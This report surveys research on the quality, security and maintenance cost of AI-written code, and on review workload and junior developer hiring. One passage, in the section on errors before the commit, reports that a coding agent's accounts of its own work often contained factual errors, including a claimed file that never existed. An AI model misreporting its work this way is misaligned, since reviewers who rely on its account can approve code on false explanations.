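A doubled load is more worrying if it falls on the few people who know a codebase best. The main evidence that it does comes from the first version of GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as people typed. Copilot officially supported five programming languages when a limited preview began in June 2021. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) compared Microsoft's open-source projects in those languages with its projects in seven others, over the year before and the year after the preview began. The study covered 2,755 repositories and 1,699 contributors.

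Core developers, the most active quarter of contributors, reviewed 6.5% more pull requests after Copilot arrived and made 19% fewer commits. The least active quarter made 43.5% more commits. Pull requests also needed 2.4% more follow-up commits before merging, which suggests that the code was slightly worse when first submitted.

The title's claim is stronger than this evidence supports. The researchers could not see who used Copilot, so anything else that affected the two groups of languages differently could have produced the result. They estimated that each core developer reviewed about 10 more pull requests a year and made 164 fewer commits. Ten reviews are unlikely to take as much time as 164 commits, so something else probably explains most of the drop. The study also predates coding agents, so it gives an early sign of where the work may go but can't show how large the burden is in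 2026.

Newer evidence shows that open-source maintainers now receive more proposed changes, and that AI reviewers do not clearly reduce their workload. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) extended earlier trends in 294 widely used projects to predict their activity in 2025. More pull requests arrived than predicted, and projects accepted a smaller share of them. Among people who contributed only once, the acceptance rate was 18% below the prediction. The study can't confidently attribute these differences to AI because it had no comparison group unaffected by AI.

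Xu, Medappa and Tunc, who also worked on the early Copilot study, examined GitHub's AI reviewer, which arrived in 2025. Their paper, *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026), compared 689 maintainers who began using it with 1,902 who did not. The users went on to handle about 10% more pull requests, with 14% more comments on each. The researchers believe the AI reviewer encouraged people to submit more changes, but maintainers may also have started using it because they expected more work.

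*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey at a large software company that received 2,590 usable responses, about 9% of the people invited. Of those who had worked as developers before AI tools, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder and 22% said it had become easier. People who used AI to review code reported slightly more difficulty than those who did not, but cause and effect are again hard to separate, since interviews suggested that many had adopted it because they were already overwhelmed. Nearly half (47%) said they more often did a less thorough review than they wanted, while 19% said they did so less often.

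The extra load may also reduce the training juniors get, because review is one place where senior developers explain what is wrong with code and why. In the survey, 62% of respondents agreed that their exchanges with authors felt less like mentoring than before, and 19% disagreed. One interviewee said that authors now passed his comments straight to a model, which made him "just a pass through back to these LLMs".

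## Counting flaws in code before release

Review records show how much code people check, but not how many flaws the code has when it reaches them. To find out whether AI-written code has more flaws than human-written code, researchers and companies have counted problems that reviewers report, warnings from static analysis, weaknesses that security scans or simulated attacks reveal, or failed tests.

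### Why flaws are not failures

None of these counts equals the number of failures users experience. Suppose an agent changes the online shop's price function, and a reviewer reports five issues: two unclear names, a badly indented line, a missing check for negative prices and a rounding error. Customers would never notice the names or the indentation. The missing check matters only if another fault produces a negative price. The rounding error would affect customers, but the developer fixes it before release. None of the five issues therefore causes a failure. If the agent also failed to update the refund code, the reviewer may miss that flaw, and customers will get the wrong refunds.

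The count also depends on whether software or people check the code. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on code from GitHub Copilot in which a static analyser found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of samples, while people who inspected the code found it in 73.84%.

### Where "1.7 times" comes from

The most repeated figure, that AI-written code has 1.7 times as many problems as human-written code, comes from CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025). The company analysed 470 pull requests from open-source projects on GitHub. It found an average of 10.83 issues per pull request in the 320 that AI had helped to write and 6.45 in the 150 it assumed humans had written, a ratio of 1.68.

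The gap was widest for readability, where AI pull requests had more than three times as many issues. Formatting problems were 2.66 times as common. Both make code harder to maintain, but users never encounter them directly. Serious issues were also more common, though by a smaller margin. AI pull requests had 75% more logic and correctness problems, and 1.4 to 1.7 times as many issues that CodeRabbit rated critical or major.

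CodeRabbit sells an AI code reviewer, which the report recommends as a remedy, and the company's own taxonomy defined what counted as an issue. The company couldn't confirm who had written the code, so it looked for signs that AI had co-written a pull request and assumed that people had written the rest. If some of the "human" pull requests contained unmarked AI code, the comparison probably understates the real difference. But developers who leave such signs may also work on different projects or take less care than other developers, which could create a difference unrelated to AI.

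### Issues per change or per line

CodeRabbit counted issues per pull request, and a longer pull request has more room for issues. A study of C++ changes at Google gives medians of 89 lines for AI changes and 33 for human ones. If CodeRabbit's pull requests had the same lengths, the result would reverse:

| | Human | AI | AI relative to human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues per pull request | 6.45 | 10.83 | 1.68 |
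| Assumed lines per pull request | 33 | 89 | 2.70 |
| Issues per 100 lines | 19.5 | 12.2 | 0.62 |

This calculation shows only that the choice of unit can reverse the answer. It doesn't show that AI code has fewer flaws per line, because the issues come from open-source projects and the lengths from one company, and it divides averages by medians. The two rates would be equal if the AI pull requests were 1.68 times as long as the human ones. At the company that ordered its developers to double their output, the median pull request grew to 1.74 times its earlier length while AI use spread, and that ratio would make the rates almost the same.

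Reviewers have reason to care about the number of issues per pull request, because they approve or reject whole pull requests. If a reviewer catches 80% of issues in both AI and human code, she misses about 2.2 in each AI pull request and 1.3 in each human one. A lower rate of issues per line may not make her work easier, since she has to stay alert through longer stretches of code without issues.

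Counting issues per line is fairer if the longer change does more work. An AI pull request that did the work of 2.7 human ones would have 11 issues instead of about 17. But if the AI took 89 lines to do a 33-line job, the extra lines would only be more to read, and padding the code would lower its issue count per line. The best measure would be issues per completed task, which requires people and AI to do the same tasks.

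### The same functions, written twice

*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compares 787,562 functions that people wrote in Python, Java and C for open-source projects with versions written by three AI models. The models worked from each function's name, inputs and written description. Static analysers then checked every version, human and AI, against hundreds of rules, excluding those about style and documentation.

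The table shows warnings per 100 functions, with warnings per 100 lines in brackets. The rates are rough calculations from the study's totals and average lengths.

| Author | Python | Java | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150 (12) | 91 (6) | 80 (3) |
| OpenAI models | 65 (10) | 73 (8) | 68 (5) |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 112 (20) | 109 (14) | 99 (14) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 202 (28) | 56 (8) | 85 (7) |

The models' code had fewer warnings per function than human code in five of the nine comparisons, but more warnings per line in eight of the nine. This time, counting by line makes AI look worse, because the AI functions were only about half as long. In Python and in Java, only one of the three models exceeded the human total, although the paper's summary says that AI code had substantially more defects than human code in both languages.

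A shorter function isn't necessarily better. Improta and colleagues think the models left out error handling and unusual cases, and an analyser may not warn about missing code. They did not check whether the functions worked. DeepSeek-Coder returned nothing for about 7% of the Python functions, and an empty answer has no defects to count.

The types of warning differed more clearly than the totals. Human code had the problems of large, old programs, such as Java functions with too many branches. The models often wrote functions that accept a value and never use it. In C, DeepSeek-Coder did this about five times as often as people, and Qwen2.5-Coder three times as often. The unused value may be harmless, or it may mean that the model left out part of the task. If the shop's price function receives the customer's currency but doesn't use it, some customers will pay the wrong amount.

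A single rule can also distort a total. Nearly half of the warnings about human-written Python code came from one rule against using parts of an object marked as internal. Experienced developers often do this on purpose. Without that rule, the total for human-written code would fall from about 429,000 to 227,000.

The security results varied by programming language. In Java, a scanner found weaknesses in 3% of human-written functions and in 6% to 20% of the models' versions. In Python, the figures were 5.6% for people and 5.7% to 8% for the models. In C, human code had the most high-severity findings, mainly because people more often wrote code that could write data past the end of the memory set aside for that data. The AI versions had fewer of these faults but usually more race conditions, in which the result depends on the timing of events.

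These models are old; the OpenAI model for Python and Java was GPT-3.5-turbo, from the early days of ChatGPT. The researchers also tried Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, on 600 functions that earlier models had handled badly. On these functions, Claude's code was nearly as long as the human code in Python and Java, and the overall difference in warnings had almost disappeared (933 for Claude, 947 for people). But the scanner still found security weaknesses in 30.2% of Claude's functions, compared with 22.7% of the human ones, with the clearest gap in Python.

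### Faults that are hard to recognise

Static analysers are best at finding faults that follow a fixed pattern. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 126 studies, the latest from June 2026, and found that functional bugs and stability bugs were the most common. Researchers attributed many of these bugs to hallucination, such as when a model uses a function that doesn't exist. That mistake is easy to catch because the program usually fails as soon as it reaches that line.

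Gao and colleagues also describe a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers, who found most bugs in AI code easy to identify. The hard-to-identify ones came from misunderstood requests, unconfirmed assumptions or overlooked unusual cases, which resemble the mistakes people make. Misunderstandings were also the hardest to fix. Thirty-four opinions are limited evidence, but they fit the benchmark results in which stronger models mostly failed by producing code that built successfully but behaved wrongly. An analyser's general rules are unlikely to catch such faults.

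### Errors before the commit

Agents also correct some of their own errors before anyone else sees the code. To count these, Leith (*Between the Commits*, 2026) studied a 21,000-line Python tool for which Claude had written all the code and tests. He searched the records of Claude's working sessions for cases where a test failed, Claude edited something and the test then passed. An AI model sorted the cases by cause, setting aside those where Claude had broken the code on purpose to see whether the tests would fail. A person then checked every case that the model had classed as an error.

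Claude made a real error in 15 of the 105 instances in which it generated code. The program's logic was wrong in four (3.8%), the new test was wrong in eight (7.6%), and in three (2.9%) Claude had changed the program correctly but had not updated the tests to match. Claude fixed all 15 errors before committing the changes, so they do not appear in the project's history. Counting every failed test as a fault in the program would have given 15 faults instead of four.

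The 3.8% is a minimum, because Claude's own tests may have missed other errors. It is based on only four cases, so the rate at which tests exposed faulty logic could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5% to 9%. The study covers one project. It has no human baseline because developers' errors before a commit normally go unrecorded too.

Leith also checked what Claude told its user about the code and found that roughly one in every four or five responses contained at least one factual error. In one case, Claude said the user couldn't open a file because it was in Claude's separate working area, but the file had never existed. A reviewer who relies on an agent's account of its own work may therefore approve code based on a false explanation.

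### Security flaws by model generation

Code can do everything its user asked for and still be insecure. Suppose a shop's software writes each customer's message to a log, one message per line. A customer who types a line break can add a second line that looks like a genuine entry, such as a record of an approved refund. Tests based on ordinary customer behavior would still pass.

Santos de Moura and colleagues tested whether newer models avoid such flaws. They gave 119 small tasks to 32 models from seven families, covering three successive releases of each family, and had each model attempt every task 100 times. The instructions never mentioned security. One set of tests checked whether the code worked, and another ran it on input designed to exploit a particular weakness. The researchers then calculated a gap:

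gap = share of code that works − share that works and is secure

The share of attempts that worked but were insecure fell from 30% with OpenAI's GPT-4o to 13% with its GPT-5.6 Sol. The drop came with GPT-5 in 2025, and the 2026 model did not lower the share further. For Google's models, the share barely changed and was still 28% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. But more of their code worked, up from 69% to 94%, and by subtraction the share that both worked and was secure rose from about 38% to 66%.

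An earlier study by Cannavale and colleagues concluded that models were becoming "smarter, but not safer". The larger study contradicts the "not safer" part, since the newest flagship model in every family wrote more secure code than the family's first. Some of the gain may come from models having seen these public tasks in training. No family closed the gap, and nearly all the models wrote code that allowed forged log entries.

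Some newer models also produced code with flaws that earlier ones had avoided. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model, wrote less secure code than its predecessor, GPT-5 mini, on most of the 16 worst types of weakness. A team that switches to a newer model can't assume its code will become more secure.

How often models write insecure code also depends on the available tools. On tasks that involved checking a digital signature, 73% of the working Go code was insecure, compared with 4% of the Python code. The Python library does not run until the programmer names the method of checking, so the models almost always named it.

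Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) is less encouraging. The company, which sells security testing, reports that models pass its security tests 56% of the time on average and that this figure hasn't changed. The best of the 11 models it added this year, GPT-5.5, passed 68%, while six of the others scored between 50% and 53%. An average over many different models can stay flat while the best ones improve, so comparing successive releases within a model family is a better test of progress.

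### Security in real projects

Agents do much worse on harder tasks. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) took real projects, removed code where there had once been a known vulnerability, and asked six agents to write it again. The agents wrote working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 16.4% to 25.1%. Claude Fable 5 did best. Several of the researchers work at Alibaba, whose Qwen model was one of the six and also helped write the tests, though it ranked in the middle. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) reports a similar gap on 186 Python tasks, where an agent running GPT-5.4 passed the functional tests on 93% and the security tests on 28%.

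The result shows that working code is poor evidence of secure code, even from the strongest agents tested. The share of everyday AI code that is insecure may not be three-quarters, because Wu and colleagues favoured large projects and vulnerabilities whose repair touched many lines and files. People wouldn't necessarily do better either, since every task comes from a place where the original code was insecure and would have scored zero.

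Telling the model to be careful helps only partly. *SecureForge* (2026) found that leading models still wrote vulnerable code more than 13% of the time, even when researchers asked for secure code and supplied guidelines.

The rest of the codebase also affects what an agent writes. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) removed a piece of code from a real C or C++ project and asked agents to replace it. They ran each task twice, changing only whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. The similar code might check that data fits into the available memory in one version and omit the check in the other. Insecure similar code lowered the rate at which agents wrote secure code by 35.4 percentage points on average. The experiment had only 20 pairs of tasks, but all the agents showed the effect, including those running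 Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. When agents wrote a separate new application beside insecure ones, the rate fell by only 3.4 points compared with having no neighbouring code.

Telling the agents to be cautious about existing code reduced the copying but did not stop it. When Sun and colleagues asked them to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases, though they had not looked for it while writing. If neither the agent nor a human reviewer looks for it afterwards, the flaw stays in the codebase, where the next agent may copy it.

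## Counting failures after code is merged

Developers could still have fixed most of the flaws counted so far before the code was released. To see how many get through, researchers track merged changes and measure how often teams revert them, how often they need a later bug fix, and how much they cost to run. AI-written code does better on several of these measures than on the earlier ones, but they miss some of its drawbacks.

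### A year of C++ at Google

The largest study, *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026), followed 3.52 million code changes at Google from April 2025 to April 2026. Google's tools record whether a person typed each piece of code or an AI tool generated it, which most researchers have to guess. AI's share of new code in the company's main languages rose from 29% to 69% over the year. The study compares quality only in C++, a language that programmers often choose when speed matters, using a sample of about 350,000 reviewable changes.

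A blocking thread is a reviewer's objection that the author must resolve before merging. A sanitizer checks a program as it runs and reports errors such as the use of memory the program has already freed.

| Measure | AI relative to human | Counted per |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking review threads | 1.92 | change |
| All review comments | 1.39 | change |
| Time to merge | 1.19 | change |
| Build failures | about 1.3 | change |
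| Sanitizer findings | about 1.3 | change |
| Reverts | about 0.9 | change |
| Static warnings about efficiency | 1.23 | line |
| Static warnings about correctness and safety | 0.94 | line |

AI changes caused more trouble before they were merged, but developers reverted them slightly less often afterwards. Tran and colleagues conclude that automated checks and reviewers catch the fatal errors, and that the lasting burden of AI code is the upkeep and computing it requires.

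The first six ratios are not adjusted for length, and the typical AI change was 2.7 times as long as the typical human one. By a rough calculation, AI code had about 30% fewer blocking threads per line than human code, and half as many sanitizer findings. The difference in length probably explains why AI code had more sanitizer findings per change but fewer correctness warnings per line.

Two kinds of warning made up 82% of the excess warnings in AI code. Nearly all of the first kind were about housekeeping, such as a file that lists the wrong files as its sources. Warnings of the second kind were about needless copying. For example, a function that copies a list of 10,000 orders when it could use the original gives the right answer but wastes time and memory. AI code also contained about twice as many loops and made less use of the standard library, whose functions experts have already optimized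 for speed.

This waste seems to take up computing time and memory on users' machines, or at least on Google's. The researchers compared about 6,000 functions written mostly by AI with about 6,000 written mostly by people, matched by how much developers had edited them. Over the year, computing time grew to 1.31 times its starting level for the AI functions and 1.25 times for the human ones, a difference of about 5%. Memory use grew to nearly 1.36 times its starting level for the AI functions and 1.25 times for the human ones, a difference of about 8%. Developers may have used AI more on functions that were gaining features, which would also make their computing time and memory use grow faster, so the study doesn't show how much of the difference AI caused.

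Tran and colleagues found no clear link between the time or rounds of review and whether inefficient code survived. They had expected tired or trusting reviewers to let more of it through.

The study treats all AI code as one group, from single lines suggested by old autocomplete models to whole changes written by recent agents. The researchers could not tell which model had written which code. The early models may have caused most of the problems, so the ratios are a poor guide to the agents of late 2026.

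### Telling the model what to avoid

Tran and colleagues also tested whether better instructions would reduce the waste. They took 50 C++ functions that each had at least one of the efficiency warnings, deleted the working part of each, and had a coding agent write it again. The agent received no feedback, general feedback, or feedback that named the kinds of inefficiency to avoid. The researchers ran each version three times.

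| Instructions | Efficiency warnings per function | Efficiency score |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1.28 | |
| No feedback | 1.26 | 0.294 |
| General feedback | 1.22 | 0.342 |
| Specific feedback | 1.12 | 0.385 |

Specific feedback lowered the number of warnings by 11% and raised the efficiency score by 31% compared with no feedback. The researchers take this as evidence that the weaknesses come largely from how companies set up the tools rather than from fixed limits of the models.

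A rewritten function scored 1 if it ran more efficiently than the original, 0.5 if it was about equal and 0 if it was worse. The average of 0.385 means that even with specific feedback, the agent made functions less efficient more often than it improved them. The sample was small, at fifty functions, and the researchers chose them because they had the problem that the feedback described.

### Tracing a bug to its source

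To count the faulty changes that teams repair instead of reverting, a researcher has to identify the earlier change that made each repair necessary. The usual method, SZZ, is named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who introduced it in 2005.

Suppose the line of code behind the online shop's $10 discount for orders of $100 or more has this history:

| Month | Who changed it | The line afterwards |
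|---|---|---|
| March | Ana | `if (total > 100)` |
| June | A coding agent | `if (orderTotal > 100)` |
| September | Ben | `if (orderTotal >= 100)` |

Ana made the mistake by leaving out the "=". The agent only renamed a variable, and Ben fixed the bug. SZZ works backwards from the fix:

1. Find the changes that fixed bugs, from words such as "fix" in their descriptions or from links to bug reports. This finds Ben's change.
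2. List the lines that the fix removed or altered. Here there is only one.
3. Look up which earlier change last touched each of those lines. The version history stores this information.
4. Discard any change that can't be the cause, such as one made after someone had reported the bug.

Because of the renaming, SZZ wrongly attributes the bug to the agent instead of Ana. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* (Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues, 2021) describes variants that avoid some errors of this kind by ignoring changes to comments, spacing or the arrangement of code.

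Other errors are harder to avoid. If the bug is a missing check, the fix may only add lines, so SZZ has no old line to trace. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (Lyu, Kang and colleagues, 2023) found this in about 17.5% of bug fixes in the Linux kernel.

The change that caused a bug may also be in a different file from the fix. In one Linux case, a developer changed a number that several files shared, but didn't add the conversion that one of those files then needed. The later fix edited that file, and SZZ searches only the history of the file that was fixed, so it can't find the change that caused the bug. More than 13% of the changes that caused bugs had no file in common with the fix. This matters especially for AI code, because agents given large refactorings often stopped before they had changed every file. If an agent updates the shop's price function but doesn't update the refund code,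 SZZ will attribute the bug to whoever last edited the refund code.

Linux developers record which change caused each bug they fix, and Lyu and colleagues used 76,046 of these pairs of causes and fixes to test six versions of SZZ. For each version, between 40% and 60% of the changes it flagged had caused a bug (its precision), and it found between 40% and 60% of the changes that had caused one (its recall). Higo, Kondo and colleagues (2026) write in *SZZBench* that many studies still depend on SZZ, and that such overall scores can't show why a version fails.

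### Reverts in open source

Two studies compare how often open-source developers revert the work of particular agents. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, June 2026) presents a census of agents' commits across more than 180 million repositories. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, September 2026) follows pull requests from five agents for 90 days after merging.

| Agent | Commits reverted (Khosravani and Mockus) | People, same projects | Pull requests reverted (Kraishan) | People |
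|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% | 10.5% | 11.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% | | |
| Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% | | |
| OpenAI Codex | | | 6.1% | 11.5% |
| Devin | | | 14.5% | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | | | 12.5% | 11.5% |
| Cursor | | | 11.4% | 11.5% |

In the census, developers reverted Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human ones and OpenHands' commits 34% more often. Khosravani and Mockus suggest that people use OpenHands more in new projects, where they try things out and undo them. In Kraishan's study, only Codex and Devin differed clearly from people, in opposite directions. The differences between agents are larger than any overall difference between agents and people, so an average for "AI code" depends heavily on which agents a study includes.

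The human rates in the two studies, about 1% to 1.6% and 11.5%, are too far apart to be measuring the same thing. They differ partly because a pull request can contain several commits. Kraishan also searched all later commits to the file that a pull request had changed most, looking for revert-style messages. As he describes the method, a pull request would count as reverted even if someone had undone a different change to that file. That would inflate the figures most for files that many people edit.

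The human and Codex pull requests also came from different sets of repositories. The human ones came from 810 repositories, where all five agents together had 9,750 pull requests. Kraishan's revert figure for Codex alone covers 17,756, so at least 8,000 of those came from other repositories. If those are less active projects where people seldom revert anything, the comparison will make Codex look better than it is.

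Kraishan also counted follow-up commits, as a sign of how much upkeep the code needed, and found only a negligible difference per pull request between Claude Code and people. For every 100 lines changed, Claude Code had a median of 0.5 follow-up commits and people had 5.3, but Claude Code's median pull request was also nearly ten times as long (495 lines, against 52).

In both studies, the human group probably includes some AI code, because tools such as Cursor often leave no trace in a commit. Khosravani and Mockus could identify Claude Code's commits because they usually carry its name. Even so, a search for Claude Code's own account found only 3.3% of the commits that a combination of methods found.

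### Bugs traced to agents' changes

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, July 2026) used SZZ to compare 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people, matched by project and period. All came from popular Python projects. The researchers divided the time each project had used agents into four equal parts. In all four, a smaller share of the agents' pull requests had introduced a bug, but the difference was statistically significant only in the last, where it was still very small.

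In an earlier test by Rosa and colleagues, the version of SZZ that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues used had a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 0.67. Errors on this scale can hide a large difference. Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI changes and 50 of 1,000 human changes actually introduce bugs. SZZ would correctly flag about 67 of the AI changes and 34 of the human ones. At a precision of 0.39, it would also wrongly flag about 157 harmless changes, or 79 in each group if they are spread evenly. That makes about 146 flagged AI changes and 112 flagged human ones, so a bug rate twice as high would look only 30% higher. Their result therefore makes a very large excess of bugs in agents' merged code unlikely, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

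The share of agents' pull requests that introduced bugs also fell between the second and third periods. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues suggest that agents and reviewers improved. However, data collection ended in November 2025, so people had less time to discover bugs in the later changes, which would also make the share fall.

The census has a cruder measure that favours agents more strongly. For each bug fix by a person, Khosravani and Mockus checked whether an agent had written the previous commit to the same file. Claude Code had written these commits only a third as often as its share of all commits would predict. OpenHands and Aider were also well below their predicted rates.

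But the measure leaves out bugs that agents fixed. A developer who has Claude Code write a feature may well have it fix the feature's bugs too, and 55% of Claude Code's commits had bug-fix wording, compared with 42% of human commits in the same projects. The researchers checked their shortcut against ordinary SZZ on 357 cases, and the two agreed on whether an agent or a person was responsible in 99% of them. But SZZ attributed only 1.1% of the cases to agents, so a method that always chose a person would have agreed almost as often.

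### A lasting cost in Cursor projects

An earlier study, *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), followed whole projects instead of individual changes, and its results are less favourable to AI. It compared 806 open-source projects that had started using the AI code editor Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that had not. It used the same kind of difference-in-differences method as the later study of the company that ordered twice the output.

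In the first month after adoption, developers in the Cursor projects added three to five times as many lines of code as expected. That gain had disappeared after two months. Static-analysis warnings and code complexity stayed higher, averaging 30% and 42% above expected levels after adoption. The complexity score rises with the number of branches and loops, especially nested ones, because they make code harder to follow.

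Much of this is the result of having more code. When He, Miller and colleagues allowed for the size of the codebase, Cursor no longer had a clear effect on warnings, and the increase in complexity fell to about 9%.

The researchers estimate that when complexity doubles, developers add about 65% fewer lines the next month. This isn't enough to explain the lost speed, because by their estimates complexity would have to triple, or warnings rise fivefold, to cancel the gain from Cursor. They think many developers probably also became frustrated with Cursor and used it less. The researchers could see only that someone had added a Cursor settings file to the project, not whether anyone kept using Cursor.

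The typical project in the study was small, with three contributors, and the models are now old. Some of the comparison projects also used other AI tools. The study is evidence that the code is harder to maintain, but it did not count failures, so it doesn't show whether the code breaks more often.

### Why fewer reverts can go with worse code

One explanation is that developers give AI easier tasks. In this invented example, AI does worse than people on both easy and hard tasks:

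| | AI changes | Human changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reverted, easy tasks | 1.5% | 1% |
| Reverted, hard tasks | 8% | 5% |
| Share of tasks that are easy | 90% | 50% |
| Reverted, all tasks | 2.15% | 3% |

Developers still revert fewer AI changes overall, because nine in ten are easy. There is some evidence that AI gets easier tasks in real projects too. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that people used agents most for documentation, testing and updating the libraries a project depends on. A correction to documentation can't break the program. But the type of task is only a rough guide to its difficulty. Khosravani and Mockus examined a large collection of pull requests and found that agents' changes were new features more often than people's (43% against 29%), and a new feature can be trivial or very hard.

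Checks before the merge also remove many of the worst changes. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues estimated that project maintainers accept between 43% and 84% of AI agents' pull requests, depending on the agent, and about 85% of human ones. A count of reverts leaves out the rejected changes and any work spent fixing them. One developer closed a pull request by Codex unmerged after noting that it "did a decent job, but I had to fix a lot". At Google, reviewers raised nearly twice as many blocking objections to each AI change as to each human one, and the low revert rate may depend on that effort.

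Some problems don't lead to reverts. Developers are unlikely to undo a working change because it made a function 5% slower or a file harder to read. If the agent edits the shop's price function so that it copies the whole product list each time it runs, customers still see the right prices, but the computing bill rises and the next developer needs more time to understand the code.

Another possible explanation is that AI's merged code really is more reliable than people's for the same tasks. None of these studies assigned tasks at random, so they can't separate that explanation from the others.

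### Public vulnerabilities and incident rates

Counts of security holes in released software measure harm more directly, but they are weaker evidence about AI. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* tracks entries in public vulnerability databases that its researchers can link to AI-written code. It listed 78 from May 2025 to late March 2026. The monthly number rose from 6 in January to 15 in February and 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*.

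For each vulnerability, the tracker finds the change that fixed it, then uses an SZZ-style search to find the change that introduced it. It checks the introducing change for an AI tool's signature, such as a line naming the tool as co-author. A small AI model then assesses whether that change caused the vulnerability. The method misses any AI code without a signature, a limitation noted in the tracker's documentation, and it can't be used on closed-source software.

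The rise doesn't show that AI code became less secure, because developers may have produced more of it or more tools may have begun to sign their work. To calculate a rate, the researchers would need to know the total amount of AI code. The low number doesn't show that AI code is safe either. The tracker scanned 46,831 security advisories, but only 24%, or about 11,200, had a fix it could use. Of those, 78 (0.7%) were linked to AI, but many of the others may involve unsigned AI code or code that people wrote years before agents existed.

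In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, also describes the count as a lower bound and not a ratio. He estimates that the real number is 5 to 10 times higher. His example is OpenClaw, a project that appears to be largely AI-written and has more than 300 security advisories. His team could confirm AI's role in only about 20 of them.

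Vendors' figures on incidents per pull request have different weaknesses. An incident is usually a failure serious enough for a team to respond to, but companies set that threshold differently, and incidents can also come from hardware, traffic or old code. If a company compares its rates before and after adopting AI, other changes in between could explain any difference. The rate also depends on the size of pull requests. If a team combines the same work into half as many pull requests, the same number of incidents will produce twice the rate. Vendors that sell code review or monitoring also benefit from alarming figures, as CodeRabbit does from its count of issues.

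### When the number of changes grows

Even an accurate revert rate describes only the risk of each change. In the formula for escaped defects, E = N × p × (1 − d), the share of changes that are defective and get through is p × (1 − d). Suppose that 2% of human changes have a defect that escapes, and that the share for AI changes is 0.9 times as high, like the revert rate at Google. The number of escaped defects then depends mostly on N:

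| Situation | Changes | Share with an escaped defect | Escaped defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People write every change | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| AI writes them all | 1,000 | 1.8% | 18 |
| AI writes twice as many | 2,000 | 1.8% | 36 |
| AI writes eight times as many | 8,000 | 1.8% | 144 |

An increase of only 11% in the number of changes would cancel AI's advantage. If the share of AI changes that fail were as far below people's as Claude Code's revert rate was in the census, the break-even increase would be 47%. With Codex's rate in Kraishan's study, it would be 89%. The company that ordered its developers to double their output exceeded all three thresholds, since its pull requests tripled while the share it reverted stayed nearly flat. Users may still be better off if the extra changes add enough useful features or fix enough old bugs, but they will meet more new failures.

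The formula can also show how much the failure rate after merging depends on the checks. Suppose that 10% of human changes are defective and the checks catch 80% of them, so 2% of human changes are merged with defects. If 13% of AI changes are defective, in line with the ratio of build failures at Google, and only 1.8% are merged with defects, the checks must be catching about 86% of the defective ones. Some of that improvement takes no skill, because build failures are detected automatically. But if the checks caught only 80% of the defective AI changes, 2.6% of AI changes would be merged with defects, and AI code would have a higher failure rate than human code.

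## Surveys, interviews and employment data

Whether companies will have enough people able to judge code in ten years depends on how many juniors they hire now and what those juniors learn at work. Researchers can partly measure hiring from payroll records, but to study learning they have mostly had to ask developers and the seniors who review their code.

### Fewer young developers on the payroll

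Employment of US software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by 20% between October 2022 and July 2025, according to Sivan's newsletter summary of a Stanford study. The study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), uses records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States.

In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) published a revision with data up to June 2026. It shows developers only in a chart and concentrates on every occupation that AI could affect, including accountants and customer service staff. The researchers ranked occupations by how far language models could do their tasks and divided them into fifths. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. The main result comes from dividing one by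 the other:

0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81

Young people's employment in exposed jobs is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with other jobs. By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The 19% figure covers a much larger group than the 20% figure for developers and is based on a different comparison, so it is not an update of that figure.

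The gap opened because companies hired fewer young people, not because more of them left. Young workers in exposed jobs became less likely to leave, and the drop was at least as large as for young workers in other jobs. A company can lose all its 22- to 25-year-olds in four years without dismissing anyone if it hires no replacements as they turn 26.

### Interest rates, pandemic hiring and other explanations

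Companies had reasons besides AI to hire fewer people. US interest rates began rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and many technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several explanations by comparing the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed, then allowing for other differences between them.

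| Allowing for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points |

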